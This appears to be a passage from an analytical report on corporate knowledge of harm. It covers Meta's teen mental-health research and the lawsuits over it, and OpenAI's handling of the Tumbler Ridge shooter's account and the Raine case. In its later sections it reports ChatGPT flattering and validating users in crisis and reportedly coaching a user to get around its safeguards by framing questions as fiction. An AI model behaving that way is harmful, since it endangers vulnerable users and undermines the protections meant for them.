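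Other researchers doubt there is any average effect. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who think social media has done great damage to teenagers, objected that he had combined breaks from social media of about a day with breaks of several weeks. People who give up a habit may feel worse at first, so including the short breaks could hide a benefit that appears later.

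None of these trials settles what Instagram does to a 13-year-old. The two large ones studied adults, and all of them measure what happens when one person leaves while their friends stay. A teenager who leaves alone may miss parties that they would not miss if the whole class left. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, avoids the second problem by studying Facebook's early years, when it opened at one American college after another. Students' mental health got slightly worse after it arrived, by about 0.085 standard deviations, though Facebook in 2005 had little in common with Instagram today.

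A small average effect can matter a great deal when an app has millions of users. Suppose 10 per cent of users score above the threshold for depression, and leaving the app would improve everyone's score by 0.06 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, leaving would reduce the share above the threshold to about 9 per cent, which is about 100,000 fewer people among ten million users. A manager could honestly think the effect unimportant after reading that it was "small", but not after doing this calculation.

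### Lawyers in the research department

In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court ruled that Meta could not keep certain exchanges between its lawyers and researchers secret. The District was suing the company over harm to young users. Williams found evidence that lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" findings about teenagers in order to reduce the company's liability. Legal advice is usually protected, but not when a client uses the advice to further a crime or fraud, and she held that this exception applied.

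Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate, and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. Lawyers sometimes make research more accurate, for instance by changing "causes" to "is associated with" when the study was only a survey. The judge needed far less evidence to lift the protection than the District would need to prove fraud at trial, so the ruling does not establish that Meta deceived anybody.

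Lawyers' edits to research reports affect how much later documents prove. If lawyers remove the most alarming sentence from a report, an executive who reads it may really not know what the researcher thought, and the company has partly caused his ignorance. An investigator needs the drafts, and the names of the people who saw them, before she can treat a mild final version as evidence that Meta had found nothing serious.

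### Correlation, causation and fixes

The documents bear on three separate claims about what Meta knew.

| Claim | Main documents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use and distress went together | Survey slides of 2019, emails to Zuckerberg, a 2022 study of late-night use | The figures mostly rely on teenagers' reports about themselves |
| The apps caused some of the distress | Project Mercury, employees' remarks about addiction | A short pilot that people's expectations could have affected, and opinions in chats |
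| Meta knew of fixes and declined them | Records on beauty filters, private accounts and like counts | Doubt about how well some of the fixes worked |

The evidence for the first claim is very strong. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described some of it in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2019 Zuckerberg received an email with statistics on "problematic use" and a reference to growing scientific evidence that Facebook was bad for well-being. When a lawyer asked him under oath whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, he said yes. An internal presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of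 Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

Meta defined "problematic use" by whether people feel they lack control over their use and think it is hurting their lives, rather than by how much time they spend. Zuckerberg's answer therefore concedes that many users blame the apps for harm, though not that those users are right.

In December 2020, according to the school districts' brief, a Senate committee asked the company in writing whether it could determine if greater use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety, and the company replied "No". Raychoudhury's point about method partly supports that answer, since a survey of who blames Instagram does not measure a correlation between use and depression. But a senator reading it would have thought the company had nothing relevant to report.

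Much of the evidence on causation consists of employees' remarks. One wrote that some users were "addicted to our products", and another that "IG is a drug", adding that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, "freaked out" when the writer brought up dopamine. These messages come from an enormous file, and they are not research findings. The second is more useful as evidence about Mosseri, since it suggests that he had heard the argument and did not want to discuss it. Project Mercury is better evidence of cause than these messages, and it justified a strong suspicion, but probably no more.

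However, a company can be reckless about a harm that science has not yet proved, because a suspicion can be enough to require action. Suppose managers think there is a one in three chance that late-night notifications deprive a million teenagers of sleep, and switching them off would cost $3 million a year. They can expect to help about 333,000 teenagers at $9 each. Leaving the notifications on until the harm is proved would be a strange decision, and scientific uncertainty would not explain it.

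That makes the third claim the most useful of the three for telling ignorance from indifference. The clearest example is filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, which Instagram removed in 2019 and consulted outside experts about. *Courts Find Platforms Addictive and Dangerous by Design* (Radsch, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the industry, reports that 18 experts told Meta that beauty filters were harming teenage girls. Zuckerberg brought the filters back anyway. According to complaints by state attorneys general, he wrote in 2020 that people wanted them and that he had seen no data showing harm. He later testified that a permanent ban had felt "paternalistic".

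Zuckerberg therefore knew about the warning, and the fix was already in place when he reversed it. His reasons are not absurd, since expert opinion is weaker evidence than a trial and adults may want to alter their own photographs. But few people object to paternalism towards 13-year-olds, and a ban for minors would not have affected adults. Meta also routinely tests changes to its apps on random groups of users, so it could have collected the missing data itself.

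The record on private accounts looks more like an ordinary trade-off. Meta's researchers estimated that making teenagers' accounts private by default could prevent 5.4 million unwanted direct-message interactions a day, as Radsch notes. According to the school districts' brief, the company's growth staff expected Instagram to lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year from the change. Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s in 2021, and extended the setting to teenagers generally in 2024. The delay is hard to attribute to ignorance, because Meta's staff had estimated both the reduction in unwanted contact and the loss of users.

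Hiding the number of "likes" is a weaker example. Teenagers had told researchers that the counts made them anxious, and Meta tested hiding them under the name Project Daisy. Staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that overall well-being had not changed, according to one of Haugen's documents. The school districts' lawyers cite another finding, that users without like counts were less likely to feel worse about themselves, and say Meta retreated because the change hurt its business figures. If both findings are accurate, managers had mixed evidence and could honestly have doubted that hiding likes would help much.

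In 2021 TikTok built a version of its recommendation algorithm meant to stop users from getting long runs of harmful videos, and kept about 10 per cent of its American users on the old version. Radsch describes an internal document, reported by Bloomberg, about the TikTok account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who was in that group when he died by suicide in February 2022. Companies use comparison groups to learn whether a fix works, but by this account TikTok was measuring how much the fix reduced engagement, which is a poor reason to leave children on a version that the company already believed was more dangerous.

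Meta cannot plead scientific uncertainty about sexual exploitation, because nobody disputes that it harms children, and the company could count many of the dangerous contacts in its own data. In June 2019 Meta's staff found that 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers, as the New Mexico First Judicial District Court noted. Press reports from a 2025 antitrust trial put the share for adults in general at about 7 per cent, which suggests that the recommendation system had learned what these users were looking for. In a chat from October 2020, an employee blamed a single feature, "People You May Know", for 80 per cent of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules, a finding almost specific enough to show a manager what to fix.

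### What the New Mexico jury and judge decided

The first verdict came on 24 March 2026 in Santa Fe. Jurors found that Meta had willfully broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act through both unfair or deceptive practices and "unconscionable" ones. *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that the jurors counted 75,000 violations, 37,500 of each kind, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation.

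The 75,000 violations are based on an estimate of users, not a count of injured children. The judge had told jurors to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the apps because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or would not have used them if they had been. The jury estimated 37,500, a little under a fifth of the 208,700 teenage users on which the state's lawyers had based their request for more than $2 billion.

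The finding of willfulness is the important one here, because the word "knowingly" in the Act sets a lower standard than it seems to. New Mexico's Supreme Court held in 1991 that a business makes a misleading statement knowingly even if it only should have known that the statement was misleading. Penalties, however, require willful conduct. Kevin Huff, a lawyer for Meta, told jurors that the state had to show the company had intentionally lied, and that its work on safety contradicted that claim. The jurors rejected his argument after deliberating for one day.

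The jurors were mainly judging whether Meta had been candid. *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026) lists some of what they considered, including statements by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety. They also had a checklist of what the state said Meta had failed to disclose, such as how common posts about teenage suicide were and how poorly it enforced its ban on users under 13. Meta could have willfully hidden those facts without knowing whether Instagram causes depression. The verdict shows that jurors thought Meta had misled people about risks. Like the fraud findings against the tobacco companies, it is weaker evidence of how much weight the company gave to the harm.

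In August the trial judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled on a separate claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning a continuing harm to the community that a court can order stopped. Tech Policy Press reported that he found the platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention, and to change its apps under the court's supervision for five years. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the total, including the jury's penalty, at $942 million.

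This is the strongest judicial finding on causation so far, but it does not establish what Meta knew when it made its decisions. Biedscheid relied on evidence available in 2026, including US Surgeon General advisories from 2023 and 2026, and on testimony from experts who had treated or studied teenagers. None of that can show what Zuckerberg believed in 2019. The judge also accepted that other factors, including poverty and violence, contribute to the crisis. According to IAPP, he held that Meta must deal with its share of the harm even if New Mexico's teenagers were already more vulnerable than others.

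In another New Mexico case, over privacy and content moderation on Facebook, a jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. In October 2026, a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion (Scripps News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). The jury's finding may make people trust Meta's public statements less, but it is not evidence of what the company knew about teenagers' health.

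### The Los Angeles finding of malice

A day after the first New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively since childhood and suffered from depression and body dysmorphia. It awarded her $3 million each in compensatory and punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent.

Punitive damages required a finding of malice, oppression or fraud, and on the *Verdict Form* jurors answered yes for both companies. The form asked about all three in one question, so the answer does not show which one the jurors had in mind. News reports generally said "malice", which, as California defines it, is closer to the indifference explanation than anything the New Mexico jury had to find.

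The jurors split 10 to 2 on negligence and on whether the companies could have foreseen the harm, and 9 to 3 on damages, according to the Daily Journal. Nine votes out of twelve are enough in a California civil case.

Some of the best-remembered evidence is irrelevant to malice. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes a Meta document that jurors saw: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". The document shows that Meta wanted children as users, even though its rules set a minimum age of 13. It doesn't show that the author thought the app would hurt them, and toy makers also want children as customers. The evidence on filters is more relevant because it involves a warning, a fix and a decision by the chief executive.

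The companies argued that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness, and pointed to Kaley's medical records, which described abuse at home. Jurors had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, so they could accept that she had other troubles and still find for her. The verdict concerned one woman and does not establish how the apps affect teenagers in general.

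Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from Kaley's side, quotes her as finding substantial evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of Instagram's young users. She also found substantial evidence "suggesting that YouTube prioritized its own profits" over young users' safety. Kuhl had to decide only whether reasonable jurors could have reached this verdict, not whether she would have reached it herself. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she also found substantial evidence that design features had harmed Kaley whatever content she saw. This matters because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what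 their users post.

### A settlement and an unfinished trial

The state attorneys general came closest to testing directly whether a company can know something that science has not settled. They accused Meta of deceiving the public by denying, for example, that its products were addictive. Mosseri had told Congress in 2021, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive." Meta argued that such statements could not be knowingly false, because the science of social media addiction was uncertain at best and the states had no evidence that the speakers knew otherwise. It added that the standard psychiatric manuals do not list social media addiction as a diagnosis.

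Gonzalez Rogers rejected the point about manuals in June 2026. She reasoned that an ordinary listener would not take "addictive" as a reference to a diagnosis, and could reasonably understand Meta's denials to mean that it did not design its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively. Meta's own documents used "addictive", "problematic" and "compulsive" more or less interchangeably. She sent the deception claims to trial, which meant only that a jury could reasonably side with the states.

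The trial began in August with four states, but Meta settled during the second week, before a jury could reach a verdict, for up to $17.1 billion. About $12 billion of this is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on whether rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms, as Bansal and Hendrix explain. Meta denied the allegations, and the agreement expressly sets no legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Meta faced claims for roughly $200 billion, according to Calvert (2026) in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. A company facing claims that large might settle even if it thought it would probably win, so the payment is poor evidence about anyone's state of mind.

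We can learn slightly more from the changes Meta accepted. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a block on overnight use, limits on notifications, hidden like counts and a ban on cosmetic-procedure filters for users under 18, and says that Meta will make the changes within months. They were evidently feasible, but Meta may not have thought they would work when it declined some of them years earlier. The clause about rivals also suggests a motive, since an app that locks teenagers out at midnight may lose them to one that stays open. If Meta declined changes because it feared losing users, it may still have cared about their sleep, but it cared more about its market share.

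The same agreement ended Tennessee's trial in Nashville before the jury reached a verdict, so the outcome doesn't show what the jurors thought Meta knew. They heard opening statements on 27 July, according to CVN's *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026), and the trial was nearing its end when the parties settled on 26 August. Tennessee's share is $751.9 million, as Baker Donelson reports.

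### The appeals

Canadian Lawyer's *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* reports that Meta filed notice of appeal against the Los Angeles verdict on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. The arguments were to follow in later filings. *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Meta's public statements have focused on Section 230 and the First Amendment, and that YouTube has also argued that it is not a social media platform. An appeal court could therefore throw out the verdict without deciding whether anyone acted with malice. Meta has also said it will appeal in New Mexico.

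Other cases have revealed little about the companies' state of mind. In May, Meta and other companies settled the first test case brought by a school district, one of about 1,200 such cases, according to Fortune (2026). The second test plaintiff in Los Angeles dropped his claims against Meta without payment days before jury selection, the Daily Journal reported. In August, a federal appeals court unanimously rejected an attempt by Meta and TikTok to use Section 230 to stop the federal lawsuits before trial, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). The settlement with the states did not end the claims of individuals and school districts, so other juries may still see the documents on Project Mercury and the filters.

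## AI companies: what the records show so far

Meta's files became public after years of discovery. Most lawsuits against AI companies are much newer, so outsiders know about those companies' decisions mainly from company statements, unnamed employees who talked to reporters, and complaints, in which plaintiffs set out what they hope to prove.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then shot dead five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia counted another 27 people wounded. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier because of what she wrote there.

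OpenAI and its critics agree on the basic events of that June. An automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account, employees reviewed it, and the company banned it without telling the police. Most of the detail comes from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the matter. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders declined.

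A spokeswoman told the Journal that the account had not met OpenAI's criteria for a report, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June. O'Leary added that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

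Retellings have made the employees' warning stronger. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) says they saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". In the Journal's article, the employees saw only "potential" violence, and imminence is part of the company's criterion. The difference matters because an employee who thought the risk was imminent was saying that the account met the criterion, while one who thought it was potential may have been asking the company to go beyond it.

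The lawsuits allege much more than the Journal reported. The parents of Maya Gebala, a gravely injured 12-year-old, filed the first in British Columbia in March. They accused OpenAI of having "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass-casualty attack, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Seven families sued in California in April. Thirty more people who were at the school sued in September, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) quotes their allegation that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities.

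The September complaints also say who made that decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat against real people and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team overruled it. The global affairs team handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. One complaint blames Lehane or somebody under him, and says that Sam Altman, the chief executive, ratified the decision. But it makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand.

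Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. They report to Kwon, as does the legal department. Kwon also denied that politics or public relations played any part. But in the statement Bond quotes, he neither denies that investigators recommended a referral nor names the person who turned them down.

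In its own lawsuit, filed in California in September, British Columbia says that by staying silent, OpenAI "assumed the risk" of whatever followed (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). If so, OpenAI accepted the risk, but the phrase doesn't establish whether managers weighed it fairly.

### Knowing of a threat and judging it too small

OpenAI cannot claim that it was unaware of the account, but knowing that a user has written about shooting people is different from believing that she will do it. Novelists, gamers and frightened or angry teenagers also write about violence, and very few of them go on to hurt anyone. The test in *Farmer v. Brennan* requires that an official know the facts and also infer the risk from them. Some OpenAI employees seem to have drawn that inference, but the leaders may have read the same messages and honestly reached a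 different conclusion.

The threshold required a threat to be both credible, which concerns its probability, and imminent, which concerns its timing. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after OpenAI banned her, so anyone who judged in June that no attack was imminent may well have been right. On this reading, the main mistake was in the rule, which could exclude a user who meant to kill people, but not soon. The question about state of mind is then about the people who wrote the rule rather than those who applied it. Did they notice that it would exclude such a user, and if so, why did they accept that?

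OpenAI might have a defensible reason for not reporting users whose messages raise fears of violence. Suppose one in 1,000 such users goes on to attack, an attack kills or wounds ten people, and a call to the police would prevent half of all attacks. Reporting 1,000 users would then spare five people on average, but it would also send police to 999 people who were never going to hurt anybody, some of them in a mental health crisis. A reasonable manager could decide against reporting them. If one in 50 would attack, the same 1,000 reports would spare 100 people, and failing to report would be very hard to defend. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which rate is closer to the truth, and perhaps nobody inside had worked it out either.

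The value of a report also depends on what the police already know. The Journal reported that officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The information was split between OpenAI, which had the messages, and the police, who had the history. At the charger company, it was split between an engineer and a claims clerk within the same company. A company setting a threshold for reporting to the police should expect such splits between institutions fairly often. That history also weakens the province's claim that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting, since the police had already found reasons to worry and had acted on them.

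OpenAI has since loosened the rule. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June account to the police under the new protocol. That counts in OpenAI's favour under the counterfactual test, because a looser rule brings more work and more complaints about privacy. However, O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", and the letter is dated 16 days after the shooting. The revision therefore probably began before the attack, and the new rule may have been in force by then. If it was, OpenAI had a banned account that met the new standard while its user could still have been stopped.

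An investigator should ask whether anyone reviewed the earlier bans when the rule changed. The Logic reported that after the shooting, Evan Solomon, the AI minister, asked OpenAI to review messages it had flagged over the past year, and that he said Altman had told him reassessments were already under way. Counting the old cases that met the new rule would show how many the old rule had missed.

Altman's apology is weaker evidence than the rule change, because almost anyone would have regretted the decision after the shooting. In a letter dated 23 April, ten weeks after the shooting, he wrote that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. A spokesperson confirmed the letter's authenticity to Fortune (2026). Altman did not mention in it that employees had recommended a report. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

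### The records that would test the judgment

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which trained reviewers look at flagged conversations in context and the most serious cases go to a deeper investigation, which includes rating the overall risk using "structured criteria". If OpenAI already worked this way in June 2025, somebody should have rated the risk posed by Van Rootselaar's account.

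The investigators' rating of the threat, if they completed one, would be better evidence than any statement made since. If they rated the threat credible and imminent, whoever overruled them was not applying the threshold, and OpenAI's public explanation is wrong. If they rated it credible but not imminent, the explanation is accurate, and the dispute is about the threshold itself. If nobody completed a rating, a dozen people debated a possible massacre without following the process OpenAI had designed for such cases.

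The written recommendation and the reply matter for the same reason as the vice-president's reply to the engineer's memo in the charger example. If whoever replied asked what the investigators had seen, or how often such users turn violent, that would suggest somebody weighed the risk, whereas a reply about press coverage would support the plaintiffs.

Van Rootselaar's case could be compared with others from the same year. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of another Journal report, says that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, that staff pushed for more, and that the legal team argued for users' privacy. If those figures are right, an outside expert could read all the year's referrals, and the cases that fell just short, in a week. If OpenAI referred weaker cases than Van Rootselaar's, the threshold doesn't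 explain why it didn't refer hers.

No regulator could ask for these records in 2025. Canadian companies and their foreign competitors decide for themselves whether to report threats, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. The plaintiffs will have to get the records through discovery, if the cases get that far. In September OpenAI argued that the suits belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). But evidence about the June decision is in California. In November the company asked the judge to dismiss the suits, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

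OpenAI also asked to keep the chat logs sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's investigation, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it.

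The logs will help readers judge what the reviewers saw, but not what they thought of it. Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported this autumn that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar made "super cute" and had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If the report is accurate, these exchanges reflect very badly on the product. But they bear on the June 2025 decision only if they took place before it and in the account the reviewers were examining, since OpenAI says it did not know about her second account.

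### An update that flattered its users

British Columbia's complaint also alleges that ChatGPT has a documented tendency to mirror and validate users in crisis. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. The new version praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledges that such behaviour can raise safety concerns about mental health.

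Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI trains its models partly by giving them higher scores for better answers. For this update, it added a score based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each change in the update had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI's update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off". OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules barred models from flattering people. It chose to trust the good results over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the model's sycophancy was obvious. The company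 changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

On this account, the ignorance explanation fits fairly well. A manager can feel that something is off without realizing that a vulnerable person may get hurt. But OpenAI was partly to blame for its ignorance, because it knew what sycophancy was, had told its models to avoid it, and launched without measuring it.

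The reasoning behind the launch was also weaker than it looked. Users tend to like both improved models and flattering ones, so a trial that measures whether they like a model will come out well in either case. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and it could hardly resolve the testers' doubts. Someone who had spent an hour thinking about how flattery works might have seen this.

OpenAI's account says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. According to three employees, the team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If messages in that channel named the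 problem before 24 April and a manager who approved the launch had read them, then the warning was specific and OpenAI's account is misleading. If the messages date from after the launch, the two accounts are compatible.

The quick rollback is some evidence against indifference, but weaker evidence than recalling a charger would be, because OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day and users were already mocking the new one in public. OpenAI's commitment to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the numbers look good, is more useful evidence because keeping it will sometimes mean withholding a product that users prefer.

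OpenAI published this account on 2 May 2025, and after that it could no longer describe sycophancy as an unforeseen danger. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. Many users were upset, and within days the company gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update months earlier, and adults may have good reasons to prefer a warmer model. Still, the company accepted a known risk when it brought GPT-4o back, and an investigator could ask for the document in which somebody weighed that risk.

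### Adam Raine and the rules on self-harm

Accounts of the flattering update often mention Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself on 11 April 2025. He died two weeks before the update came out, so it cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' case is about GPT-4o's original design.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that over several months ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

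If that is accurate, the case raises a problem that Tumbler Ridge does not. About a dozen people discussed Van Rootselaar's messages, but the Raines do not say that any employee read their son's. A score in a database isn't a belief, so under the ordinary rule, which requires that an employee knew, OpenAI did not know that he was in danger. Diamantis would probably say that it did. The software had already inferred the danger, and sending the highest scores to a reviewer would have taken little effort. The number of conversations may have made reviewing them harder. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No company could have a person read all of those conversations carefully, but it could start with users whose scores stayed high for weeks.

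In the first complaint, the family accused OpenAI of cutting safety testing short to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, ahead of a Google product. They amended the complaint in October 2025, and their lawyers described the change as a move from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The new theory is based on a series of written rules about how ChatGPT should respond to users who talk about suicide.

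| Date | What the rules said, according to the amended complaint |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse to discuss self-harm |
| May 2024 | Do not change the subject or leave the conversation; let users feel heard, and point them to help |
| February 2025 | Self-harm no longer appears on the list of prohibited content; take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm |

The family says OpenAI did this to keep people talking. They also say that Adam's use rose from a few dozen messages a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, and that the share containing self-harm content rose from 1.6 to 17 per cent.

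The rules are good evidence that OpenAI thought about suicidal users and made a choice, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. They are much weaker evidence of its motive. A chatbot that answers "I can't discuss that" may leave a desperate person feeling more alone, and many clinicians would prefer it to keep listening and suggest a helpline. The rule of May 2024 could reflect that clinical view, but it could also reflect a manager's worry about usage.

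The rise in Adam's messages isn't conclusive either, because he may have been getting worse for other reasons. OpenAI could compare conversations about self-harm across millions of users before and after each change. Never making that comparison would be a serious failure. If OpenAI made it and found that at-risk users were staying longer and getting worse, the family's case would be very strong. The drafts of the rules, and any advice from clinicians that OpenAI rejected, would show more about motive than the final wording.

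The amended complaint also points out that OpenAI's rules told ChatGPT to refuse outright on copyright but were less strict about suicide. This resembles the comparison between warnings about problems that cost a company money and warnings about harm to its customers. The difference is less damaging than it sounds, because a flat refusal could harm a suicidal user but not someone asking for the text of a novel.

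The family may not need to claim that anybody at OpenAI intended harm. California allows punitive damages for conscious disregard of safety, so they could win them without proving intent. A jury that finds the claim of intent far-fetched might also become more sceptical of the rest of the case.

OpenAI answered in November 2025, denying responsibility and saying the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred under-18s from using the service without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. The company also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

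The point about his history is a serious argument about causation, but the point about misuse is weak evidence of ignorance, because a company with hundreds of millions of users knows that some are lonely teenagers who have not read the terms. Tesla had a similar difficulty with Autopilot. OpenAI had also acknowledged, on the day the family sued, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It matters when its engineers first noticed this. If they knew in 2024, the company kept offering teenagers unlimited conversations with a safeguard it knew would weaken in long ones.

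OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the lawsuit, so the controls are little evidence of what it would have done without being sued. As far as public reporting shows, no trial has yet tested the family's account of why the rules changed. Bond, surveying the litigation in September 2026, counted more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies, not including that month's filings, and mentioned no verdict. Two days later, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, put the number against OpenAI alone above 50.

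### The state suits and Florida's criminal inquiry

States can ask courts for broader changes than a family can, and they have their own powers to demand documents. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous, and of marketing it as safe and reliable, including for children.

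Florida's claim is closer to those against Meta and the tobacco companies than to the Raines'. The state has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff believed at the time. This is harder than it was with cigarettes, because OpenAI has published a lot of bad news about itself, including the account of the sycophantic update and the estimate of how many users are suicidal. A company that publishes its problems in technical posts can still mislead parents who see only the advertisements, but it is difficult to accuse it of concealment.

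Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI, reportedly the first of an AI company, over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. In a civil suit over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and was not obliged to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

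That defence is a claim of ignorance, which OpenAI can't make about Van Rootselaar's first account. If no employee read the Florida gunman's conversations before the attack, prosecutors would have to look for a guilty state of mind elsewhere, such as in decisions about what ChatGPT would tell anyone who asked similar questions. They would then need to find someone who knew that it gave dangerous answers and left it that way. A conviction would probably require more than the carelessness that could support a civil verdict.

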